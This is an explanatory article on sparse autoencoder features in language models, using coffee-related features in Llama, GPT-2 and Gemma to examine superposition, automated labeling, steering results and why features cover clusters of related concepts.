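# Broad concept features in language models: why one feature fires on coffee, cafés, brands and kitchen appliances

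## What is a feature, and what makes one broad?

In research on the inner workings of language models, a feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts people can understand. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as coffee, but many are broad, meaning they cover several related concepts. A feature that fires on the word "coffee" may also fire on espresso, cafés, Starbucks and, less certainly, coffee machines. It is unclear how much of this breadth comes from the language model and how much from the SAE.

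### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by drawing on earlier tokens in the text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. By the middle layers, this vector carries information about context as well as spelling, so "Java" on a café menu and "Java" in a programming manual have different vectors. A list of n numbers is also an arrow in n-dimensional space, and researchers look for meaning in the directions of these arrows.

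In some layers of a language model, each number in an activation vector is the output of one neuron. Neurons rarely stand for a single concept, such as coffee or tea. If they did, we could read the vector one number at a time and wouldn't need an SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

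Anthropic researchers had proposed an explanation a year earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They argued that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when coffee is present, every concept whose direction overlaps with coffee's looks slightly present too. This seldom does harm if concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most text, because overlapping concepts then rarely occur together. Hardly any text, for example, is about coffee, Korean grammar and HTTP requests at once.

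Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to compress five artificial inputs into two dimensions. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each input was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

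Those are toy networks, and some researchers now dispute the assumption that real ones work the same way. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without any superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two concepts are stored at right angles to each other, and both directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, an imaginary model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training reduces that error, so it favours the neuron that responds to two inputs.

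### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that the model does write concepts as directions, with more directions than dimensions. The directions are unknown, and an SAE is an attempt to estimate them. It takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned numbers with one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by x measures how far x points along that row. The bias b_enc raises or lowers the bar for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The outcome f is a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. A second step rebuilds the activation vector:

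rebuilt x = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, and their number is its width. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

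The first term is reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and feature activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstructed vector, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

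A tiny case shows the machinery at work. Let activation vectors have two numbers, and let the dictionary have three features whose decoder directions all have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart:

- coffee: (1, 0)
- contracts: (−0.5, 0.87)
- computer code: (−0.5, −0.87)

In this example, the rows of W_enc are the same three vectors, and both biases are zero. A token about coffee alone, at strength 2, has the vector (2, 0). Multiplying it by the rows gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so only the coffee feature fires, at 2, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. The loss is 2λ.

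Suppose "espresso" has the vector (1.8, 0.4), close to coffee's direction but not on it. The rows give 1.8, −0.55 and −1.25, so only the coffee feature fires again, and the rebuilt vector is (1.8, 0). It loses the 0.4 that set espresso apart, which leaves an error of 0.16. So even this three-unit dictionary contains a feature that covers more than one thing. A feature always covers a region, whose size depends on the weights. With these weights, the coffee feature fires on every vector whose first number is positive, which is half of the plane. A bias of −1 would narrow it to vectors whose first number exceeds 1.

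A contract for the sale of coffee, with both concepts at strength 2, has the vector (1, 1.73). The right two features fire, but each at half strength, and the squared error is 1. If all three concepts are present equally, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), and Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell whether all three concepts are present or none are. The scheme therefore depends on the concepts rarely occurring together.

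Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in March 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it fires. With 300 active features out of a million, the average density is about 0.03%, though individual features can be well above or below that.

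Later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. In all of them, the researcher chooses the width, or number of features, before training, so the width isn't evidence of how many concepts the model holds. In one dictionary of 34 million features, about 65% never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

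Some of this literature uses "feature" more loosely, to mean whatever the model itself represents. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of this looser sense without settling firmly on one. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it would count cat-plus-car as a feature when it looks like a mixture of two. "Any property a human can understand" excludes properties humans don't yet understand. They leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but admitted that this is slightly circular. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, keep to the technical sense, a unit in the SAE's large layer, and treat its relation to human concepts as something to establish case by case. That usage is safer for broad features because it doesn't assume that a coffee feature stands for coffee.

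### How a feature gets its label

The features in a trained SAE have no labels. Each is just a row, a bias and a column, so researchers have to find out what activates it. They usually start by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. If all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, then "Golden Gate Bridge" is a natural label for the feature.

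Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model does it instead. Ronge and colleagues describe the procedure, called automated explanation. The language model reads text samples on which the feature fires and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other samples. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score. Maps of a model's contents depend on such descriptions. One example is the map in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), which was drawn from 16,384 features of Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

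Labeling a feature from its strongest activations alone can hide its breadth. In Templeton and colleagues' data, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other tourist attractions and similar bridges, which such a label would leave out. A label also describes only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output.

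Steering tests how a feature affects the model's output. A researcher raises or lowers the feature's activation, has the decoder rebuild the activation vector, and puts the result back into the model. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature for transit infrastructure, setting it to five times its highest normal value. Before the change, when asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street, the model recommended walking. With the feature turned up, it recommended walking across the bridge.

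### Four links that can hold a cluster together

That transit feature fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, which are all evidently related to travel. The neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean also has many varied triggers, but no evident link between them. The two cases differ in what links the triggers, which a count of triggers can't show. Four possible links cover the coffee example.

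| Link | What the triggers share | Example | A further trigger it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | They belong to one kind | coffee, tea, cocoa | maté |
| Thematic | They play different parts in one scene | coffee, café, grinder | barista |
| Surface form | They share letters | coffee, coffin | coffer |
| None | Nothing that anyone can find | coffee, tax law, Korean text | none |

The psychology paper *Thematic relations in adults' concepts* (2001) distinguishes taxonomic groups, whose members are similar, such as animals, from thematic groups, whose members are related within a scene or event, such as cake and candles. Earlier studies had often found that children group things thematically and adults taxonomically. The paper's ten experiments showed that adults also use thematic relations when these are meaningful and salient. The relations affected how adults sorted things, what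 they inferred about them, and whether they accepted something as a member of a category. A feature that fires on both coffee and cafés therefore groups concepts in a way that people do too.

In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use coffee to explain the distinction. Coffee and beer are taxonomically similar, since both are beverages and one word can replace the other in many sentences. Coffee and a mug are different kinds of object, but they are thematically related because one holds the other. The paper also reports results on 659 word pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. A similarity measure based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind, had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings of similarity and −0.37 with those of relatedness, so the pairs it scored as more similar tended to be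 rated as less related.

Some pairs are linked by both kind and scene. Coffee and tea are both drinks, and both appear on a café's menu. Links can also form chains. Coffee is linked by scene to the coffee machine, which is linked by kind to the toaster, though toasters have little to do with coffee. This is why kitchen appliances are the doubtful members of the coffee cluster. The scene may explain why a feature fires on an espresso machine, but if the feature also fires on toasters and blenders, "coffee" is probably the wrong label.

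In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) derive the SAE's training objective from a topic model, a statistical method that sorts a collection of texts into themes by the words that occur in them. They conclude that features are thematic components rather than directions for steering, which would make thematic clusters the normal case. Their derivation concerns embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to texts or images, so it suggests but does not show that the same is true for token-by-token activation vectors.

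Some features link words by surface form. An example in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists the features that fire on the word "Bayesian". The top words for one are variants of "Ba", and beneath it is a narrower feature for "BAY", "bays" and "Bayesian". Another has "Jacobian", "Dirichlet" and "bilinear" among its top words, which are linked by subject matter. Because a single word can activate both kinds of feature, knowing that a feature fires on "coffee" isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

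A broad feature fires on many different words or settings that share a link, whereas a grab-bag feature's triggers have no common link that predicts new ones. The link has to predict new triggers because people are good at inventing links after the fact. For example, someone could connect coffee, tax law and Korean text through an importer in Seoul, but that story wouldn't predict what else the feature fires on. By the same standard, a feature for words that begin with "coff" is broad because its link predicts "coffer", even though the feature doesn't represent the concept of coffee.

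These definitions sort features by their triggers. They don't explain why the cluster forms, whether in the language model or in the training of the SAE. They also don't settle how broad a feature should be, since researchers choose the dictionary's size and a larger dictionary might give espresso its own feature. Even a feature whose triggers are clearly related may combine several things under one label, if the model treats the drink, the shop and the machine differently.

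## What do coffee features in real models respond to?

Coffee features appear at every depth of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Ronge and colleagues searched Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels. They wanted to know whether Templeton and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Sonnet, which only Anthropic can inspect, also hold for an open model. They identify each feature by layer and number, so 18/9463 is feature 9463 in layer 18.

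### A coffee feature that works in three languages

Feature 18/9463 is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The researchers gave the model a paragraph about a barista working in a busy café. The feature fired on "coffee", "espresso" and related words, and it fired more strongly on words more closely related to coffee. It also fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the paragraph, so it can't depend on English spelling alone. It did not fire on "portafilter" (the handled filter holder of an espresso machine), "ristretto" (a short, strong espresso) or "crema" (the froth on top), although the label suggests it would fire on all three.

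They also checked whether the activation rises as the text gets closer to coffee. For this they chose four sentences for each of four categories of relatedness, which they took from Templeton and colleagues. One sentence from each category gives the idea:

- Category 0, irrelevant: "The quantum fluctuations in vacuum energy remain a mystery in theoretical physics."
- Category 1, vaguely related: "Many people gather in social spaces like bistros and lounges to chat before work."
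- Category 2, loosely related: "Sometimes she opted for a macchiato instead of her usual hot chocolate."
- Category 3, clearly about coffee: "He sipped a creamy cappuccino topped with frothed milk at the busy coffeehouse."

The highest and average activations both rose from each category to the next. The average excludes tokens on which the feature did not fire, so it reflects how strongly the feature fires, not how many words activate it.

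This is decent evidence that the feature tracks coffee, but the categories differ in vocabulary as well as in topic. All four sentences in category 2 name something from a coffee menu (latte, espresso, macchiato, frappé), and none in category 1 does. One category 1 sentence is about a café that serves pastries and teas. The feature seems to respond less to a café without coffee than to a coffee drink such as a macchiato.

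### Features that follow spelling

Feature 29/30028 has the label "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff". In one test paragraph it fired on both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". It didn't fire on the coffee terms in the barista paragraph, where "coffee" is a single token.

Steering gave a similar result. A steering coefficient sets how much of a feature's vector the researchers add. Zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative coefficient subtracts the vector. Given a sentence about a funeral that broke off at "five people lowered the", the unsteered model continued with "coffin". At a coefficient of −20, it continued with the synonym "casket", as we would expect if the feature affects a spelling. At coefficients of 10 to 30, the model continued the prompt "My favorite drink is" with fluent text about coffee. A researcher who had tried only the drink prompt would have thought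 the label was correct.

The same thing happened with feature 18/6893, whose label is about the word "Morocco" but which also fires on "morsel" and "morals". With the feature turned up, the model named Morocco instead of Algeria when asked for a North African country, but it repeatedly produced "morning" when given a prompt about the start of the day. Automated labels do sometimes capture this kind of link. For example, one feature in layer 1 is labeled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

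Even feature 18/9463 may respond partly to spelling. In the paper's appendix, its highlighting appears to cover part of "Coffin", when the word stands alone, and the end of the nonsense word "covfefe". Spelling can't be the whole explanation, because the feature also responds to Japanese text, but a feature can respond to both theme and spelling.

Feature 18/14711 is labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fires on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, as the label suggests, but also on a photographer's exposure settings. When steered with a coefficient of −10, the model stopped writing that photographers adjust "the exposure of their image" and wrote about the way a picture looks. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or just has a bad label. A bad label seems more likely, because "the word exposure" would cover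 all the triggers and predict new ones, such as media exposure. But that wouldn't explain why, when the prompt was about chemical experiments, the same steering removed advice on protective glasses, although the unsteered text never used the word "exposure".

### Five coffee features in one layer

Layer 18 alone has five features with "coffee" in their labels, all from a single SAE. To test whether each covers its own part of the subject, the researchers picked ten terms to suit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" and "Latte" for a label about wine and coffee, and "Barista" and "Corner café" for one about café culture. They then measured how strongly every feature fired on every set, scaled the activations so that features could be compared, and added them up.

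| Feature | Drink terms | General coffee terms | Experience terms | Café terms | Culture terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18/7546: wine, coffee and other drinks | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 18/9463: coffee in general | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| 18/15276: experiences with coffee | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 18/17350: cafés and their culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
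| 18/28590: coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

The bold numbers show how much each feature fired on the terms chosen for it. If the labels described the features well, each bold number would be the largest in its column, but only two of the five are. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't distinguish these features. That is fair for most of them, but the café feature fired more on café terms than on any other set, and more on those terms than any other feature did.

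The choice of terms also explains some of the confusion. The culture set includes "Coffee as ritual", "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism", and the general coffee feature unsurprisingly scored 4.16 on it. The experience set includes "First sip" and "Bitter comfort", which don't mention coffee.

The drinks feature, 18/7546, scores low for another reason. It responds more to a word's position than to the word itself. It doesn't fire on "coffee" alone but does fire after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word is "poison". A better label might be "the thing someone is drinking", which predicts triggers that "wine and coffee" would not.

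Feature 17/17320, which covers coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance, depends on context in a different way. It fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The general feature 18/9463 fires on "coffee" even at the end of a string of gibberish. So three features have coffee in their labels, but the labels don't show which one responds to a word, which to a topic and which to a position in a sentence.

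The researchers also tested every feature with "coffee" in its label on a list of coffee terms. Each feature fired on at least one token, and activations were larger in deeper layers, but features often missed terms unexpectedly. Feature 27/1729, "words related to coffee", fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica". Only five features responded to "macchiato". Some of these gaps may come from how the model splits long words, because the features that responded to "cappuccino" fired only on its middle piece, "app". A feature that fires on only one piece of a word can therefore still be responding to the whole word.

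### What the same features do to the output

Steering with the general coffee feature worked in the simplest tests. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. At a steering coefficient of 2, it continued with coffee, usually black. Another prompt described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unsteered model answered "100% Arabica coffee", but at a coefficient of −2 it answered "100% natural" and went on to discuss protein.

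At higher settings the five features of layer 18 went different ways. This is easy to miss if one looks only at whether the word "coffee" appears:

- The café feature led to a person with a laptop at a local café, then to sitting and reading, and finally to fragments such as "WIFI" and "tables".
- The experience feature led to brewing, with a French press at 10 and a coffee machine at 20.
- The culture feature mentioned coffee at 5 but soon moved to tea, and by 30 it was producing "orthodox tea leaf" and "estate".
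- The drinks feature never produced coffee on this prompt. It gave mineral water at 5, wine and beer at 10, and words about celebrations at 50.

So the features differ more than their labels do, and at least one label names the wrong drink.

The general coffee feature is harder to interpret. At 10, the output named Starbucks as the model's favourite brand. At 20, it included praise for a "maker machine", and at 30 it was little more than a list: shop, beans, grounds, mug, break, grinder, house, machine, tables, filter. These outputs include the brand, the place and the appliance from our cluster, but nearly every word on the list can also follow "coffee" in a common English phrase, including "coffee break" and "coffee table", which have little to do with each other. Perhaps the added vector makes the model continue as if the previous word were "coffee". If so, the grinder in the output doesn't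 show that a grinder in the input would activate the feature.

Labels were also poor predictors of how much steering a feature needs. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee". At a coefficient of 5, the layer 6 feature had already reduced the drink answer to repetitions of "coffee", the layer 19 feature produced a sensible answer about black coffee, and the layer 29 feature left the answer as a margarita.

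Some results were odder. A feature for coffee's effects on health (15/4922) produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to fail. A tennis feature changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at 1 and reached tennis only at 2. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird at 2, 5 and 10. Each output is a single 70-token continuation with a fixed random seed. The soccer and tea results might not appear in another run, but the robin is less likely to be an accident because it appeared at three settings.

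### Activations that have nothing to do with the label

Some features fire on almost every token. One labelled "discussions or mentions of climate change" is active on 96.67% of tokens, and Ronge and colleagues found others above 90%. Text isn't about climate change that often, so such a feature can't be detecting its labelled topic in the ordinary sense, even if its strongest examples match the label.

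Some features fire hardest on the special marker that opens every text. A feature for monetary values reaches 156 there, far above its activation on ordinary words, yet steering it still changed how much the model wrote about financial figures. The general coffee feature also fires on the marker, about as strongly as on coffee. A careless list of its top triggers would therefore include the marker alongside espresso, which could mislead readers about what the feature covers.

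We don't know how common these problems are. Ronge and colleagues chose most of their examples by hand, from one model and SAEs of one width, and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few failures this easy to find are enough to worry anyone who wants to use features as a safety tool. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether a coffee feature picked at random would more likely resemble 18/9463 or the one that fires on coffins. The check of all the features with "coffee" in their labels is less selective, but it relies on labels that the rest of the study gives reason to distrust, and it would have missed any feature that fires on coffee but doesn't have the word in its label.

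### Coffee features in other models

Neuronpedia, the public website through which Ronge and colleagues accessed their SAEs, also has coffee features for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma models. For each feature it gives a label, a density and a list called "positive logits". A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token, and the positive logits are the tokens whose scores the feature's decoder direction raises most. They show what the feature promotes in the output, not what triggers it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, separates the two in its instructions for automated explanation. The labelling model looks for patterns in the activating text, then separately lists the tokens that the feature boosts.

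A feature's label can seem unrelated to the tokens it promotes. Feature 7/15261 in Llama has the same label as 18/9463, "mentions of coffee and related terms", but its top promoted tokens on Neuronpedia are "amaz", "onus" and "zimmer". Another Llama feature has a label about coffee brewing, but Neuronpedia lists "passing", "fan" and "unicorn" among the tokens it promotes. One likely reason is that positive logits measure only a feature's direct effect on the output. They leave out what later layers do with the feature's vector, which may be most of the effect for a feature in an early or middle layer.

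With that caution, these six features show how differently SAEs can divide up the same subject:

| Model and feature | Label, shortened | Among the promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0/3746 | mentions of coffee | coffee, espresso, tea, Starbucks, cocoa | 0.008% |
| GPT-2 small, 0/2796 | coffee-related terms | Coffee, Bristol, Fiji, Fernandez | 0.045% |
| GPT-2 small, 0/4803 | a coffee company, or coffee terms | ffe, ffee, Starbucks, espresso | 0.027% |
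| Gemma 2B, 10/2760 | cafes and coffee shops | Cafe, café, coffee, kafe | 0.041% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 18/28590 | coffee's cultural significance | coffee, tea, espresso | 0.034% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 28/20740 | coffee culture and experiences | coffee, caffeine, espresso, Starbucks | 0.171% |

The three GPT-2 features read the vectors that enter the model's first layer, before any information has passed between tokens. They can therefore respond only to a token and its position, not to the topic of the text. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the tokens these features promote are probably a better clue to what triggers them than they would be for features deeper in a model. If so, the grouping of coffee with tea, cocoa and Starbucks is already present in the model's vectors for single words.

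The feature for capitalised "Coffee" seems to respond to a mix of unrelated words. Neuronpedia gives it two labels, one about coffee-related terms and one about coffee and its pricing trends, and neither explains why it fires on "Bristol", "Fiji" or "Fernandez". Its density is more than five times that of the ordinary coffee feature, even though "Coffee" is surely rarer in web text than "coffee", so most of the tokens that activate it are probably something else. They may all be capitalised names, but then we would expect the feature to fire on thousands of names that have nothing to do with coffee.

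Neuronpedia lists two labels for feature 0/4803, written by different language models. One is "specific mentions of a well-known coffee company", and the other is broader, "references to coffee-related terms and products". The token the feature promotes most is the fragment "ffe", so the feature may have as much to do with spelling as with the company or coffee in general.

Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.171% for the coffee-culture feature in layer 28 of Llama, or about one token in 585. That is five times the density it lists for the coffee-and-tea feature in layer 18. Both figures come from the same collection of text, so the difference isn't due to the material. But a feature can be dense because it covers many kinds of thing or because it fires on every word of a passage about one thing, and we can't tell which from the density alone. Comparisons between models are even less reliable,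 because the text and the tokens both change.

### Shops, brands and appliances

It is well established that features in real models respond to coffee as a drink, in several languages. The same is true of cafés, since the café feature in layer 18 fires strongly on café terms. Gemma 2B appears to have a similar feature. Neuronpedia's list of the tokens it promotes contains mostly different forms of "café", with "coffee" lower on the list.

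The evidence that coffee features respond to brands is indirect. Ronge and colleagues report no test on the name of a coffee company, unless we count "frappuccino", which is a Starbucks trademark. Starbucks appears in the labels of several Llama features, so it was probably in the text that activated them. Neuronpedia labels one feature in Gemma 2 27B "coffee and coffee shops", and another of its labels gives Dunkin', mocha, joe and barista as examples. A brand can also have its own feature, such as the one Neuronpedia lists in layer 6 of GPT-2 small for "references to the brand 'Starbucks'".

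Eleven of the labels in Llama also mention cancer, usually in connection with studies of coffee drinking and cancer risk. One covers cancer, coffee consumption and marijuana usage, a combination that makes sense in medical research on habits. Such features may be about that kind of research, with coffee as one frequent example.

Appliances are the weakest part of the cluster. The general coffee feature did not fire on "portafilter", the only part of an espresso machine mentioned in the barista paragraph. "Grinder" and "Percolator" were among the ten terms chosen for that feature, but the paper gives only the total for the set, so we can't tell whether either word activated it. Another feature is labelled "references to coffee-making equipment and related terms", but the tokens that Neuronpedia lists for it include "tamp", "extraction", "shots" and "milk", which relate more to making espresso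 than to kitchen equipment in general.

The models also have separate features for appliances. One in layer 25 of Llama is labeled as covering the features and specifications of kitchen appliances. Neuronpedia lists "range", "gas", "hood" and "stove" among the tokens it promotes, and the top ten include no coffee word. A layer 30 feature for commercial food and beverage equipment promotes "counters" and "prep", and its top ten also include no coffee word. Neuronpedia gives one feature in Gemma 2 9B three labels of different breadth: electronic devices, household and kitchen appliances, and devices from microwaves and blenders to sewing machines and televisions.

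The two kinds of feature may overlap in layer 23 of Llama. One label there includes "coffee grinders and other kitchen appliances", and another includes "commercial kitchen appliances and coffee machines". These features come closest to joining coffee with kitchen appliances, but in both cases the common element seems to be equipment, not coffee.

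## Why does one feature respond to a whole cluster of related things?

Two rounds of training produce a coffee feature. First the language model learns to predict text, which determines its activation vectors. Then the SAE learns to rebuild those vectors from a few features at a time. Either round can make the feature broad. If the model gives "coffee" and "espresso" nearly the same vector, almost any SAE will have a feature that covers both. But if their vectors are clearly different and one feature still covers both, the breadth comes from the SAE.

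### Words that follow the same contexts

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into one vector and scores every token in its vocabulary by how closely that token's vector matches it. Both "coffee" and "tea" often follow "a cup of", so training moves their vectors towards the vector for "a cup of", and therefore closer to each other. Contexts such as "a cup of" and "she sipped her" are often followed by similar words, so their vectors move closer together too.

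Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the result with a table that has a row for each word, a column for each context, and a 1 wherever the word follows the context in the training text. They subtract each column's average and apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into patterns and gives each pattern a singular value that measures how much of the table it accounts for. In their theory, these patterns determine the trained vectors, and patterns with larger singular values have more influence on them.

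In an invented example, coffee and tea share four contexts, cement and gravel share another four, and each word also has one context of its own. The strongest pattern separates drinks from building materials and has a singular value of 3. The patterns that separate coffee from tea and cement from gravel each have a value of 1. By the theory's formula, the vectors for coffee and tea have a cosine of 0.2, and those for coffee and cement have a cosine of −0.6. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions.) So the vectors for coffee and tea share a part that separates them from cement, and each also has a part that separates it from the other.

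The broad pattern also appears first. For a simplified training loss, Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value. In the invented example, drinks would separate from building materials in a third of the time it takes coffee to separate from tea. They saw the same order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is trout". The model separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data but learned finer categories, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200.

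*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves that two words with exactly the same contexts receive the same vector if the prediction error is zero, and nearly the same vector if the error is small. It also proves that words with different contexts receive different vectors when the error is small enough. Espresso follows "a double" far more often than coffee does, so we should expect their vectors to be close but not identical.

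The theory behind these results is much simpler than a real model. Zhao and Thrampoulidis let each context vector take any value, but a real model has to compute it from the text. They also assume that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, though real models usually use far fewer. The theory describes the model's last step, while many of the Llama coffee features are in the middle layers. Still, when the researchers grouped GPT-2's word vectors by their strongest patterns, they found groups that people can interpret, so something like this seems to happen in a real model.

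Shared contexts mostly explain taxonomic clusters (groups of the same kind of thing), because words that fill the same slot in a sentence tend to belong to such a group. They are a better explanation for a feature that responds to "coffee" and "tea" than for one that responds to "coffee" and "barista".

### How "mug" can pick up coffee from earlier words

Attention is the only step in the model that moves information from one token to another. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the token's own vector.

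Suppose that vectors have just two numbers, one for coffee and one for crockery. In the sentence "She ground the coffee, boiled the water and reached for her mug", "mug" enters a layer as (0.2, 1.5) and "coffee" as (2, 0). Attention adds the "coffee" vector to "mug" with a weight of 0.4, so "mug" becomes (1, 1.5). A coffee feature with the encoder row (1, 0) and a bias of −0.5 would not fire on the original "mug" vector, because 0.2 − 0.5 is negative, but it fires at 0.5 on the new one. "Mug" therefore becomes one of the feature's triggers, although the feature has no particular connection to mugs.

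The Llama feature that fires on "Africa" after "coffee from" but not after "zebras from" must rely on attention, because only attention can bring in the earlier words. But the general coffee feature didn't fire on "portafilter" in a paragraph full of coffee words, so attention evidently doesn't carry a topic to every word that follows. How much of a typical coffee feature's breadth comes from attention is an open question.

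The effect is limited in Llama and GPT-2 because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "She reached for her mug and filled it with coffee", the vector for "mug" can't contain any information from "coffee", which comes later.

### Overlap that helps the model

Researchers find that related features cluster together in real models. The standard account of superposition suggests instead that a model should keep related concepts well apart, because overlapping directions cause interference and related concepts are the most likely to occur together.

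Elhage and colleagues had noticed a hint of this in their toy networks, where correlated inputs sometimes merged into a single feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied it with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia collection, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Then they trained a small network to squeeze each record into a few hundred numbers and rebuild it. The rebuilt value for a word has this form:

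ReLU(its own squared length, if the word is present + its overlap with every other word present + bias)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Starbucks's direction has a squared length of 0.4 and overlaps by 0.2 with each of coffee, latte and barista, and that the bias is −0.2. When all four words are present, the rebuilt value for Starbucks is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.8, close to the correct value of 1. When Starbucks occurs alone, the value is only 0.2, and when coffee occurs alone, it is 0 because the bias cancels the overlap. The overlap works as evidence because a text about lattes and baristas probably does mention Starbucks.

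Prieto and colleagues found that their network rebuilt "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real text, but almost not at all when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the test records that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. "December" similarly helped to rebuild "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out, as they should, because a text that lists every month isn't especially likely to be about Christmas.

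Words clustered more when the network had fewer numbers to represent them or was pushed to keep its weights small. With 200 numbers for 10,000 words, the words formed clear groups, such as sports and proper names. With 800 numbers the groups weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights. Weight decay favours clustering because clustering can work with smaller weights. If each word has its own direction and the network filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to about 10,000, or one for each word. If the words share a 200-dimensional space and the network makes use of their overlaps, the ideal total is 200.

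As a single network gained dimensions, the months moved to separate directions while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered arrangement. So a model might cluster coffee words tightly but keep words about another subject apart, depending on how frequent and correlated the words are.

Words help each other here when they occur in the same text. Correlated storage is therefore a natural explanation for thematic clusters, which shared contexts don't explain well, because "barista" often appears near "coffee" but can't replace it in a sentence. The experiment, which Prieto and colleagues call intentionally simple, has no word order or next-token prediction. It shows that the statistics of text, together with compression, are enough to produce such clusters, but not that Llama's coffee cluster arose this way.

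### One feature for four drinks

Each of these processes can give the vectors for related words a shared part and a part specific to each word. An SAE has to reconstruct these vectors with a limited number of features, and the effect of that limit is easiest to see in a numerical example.

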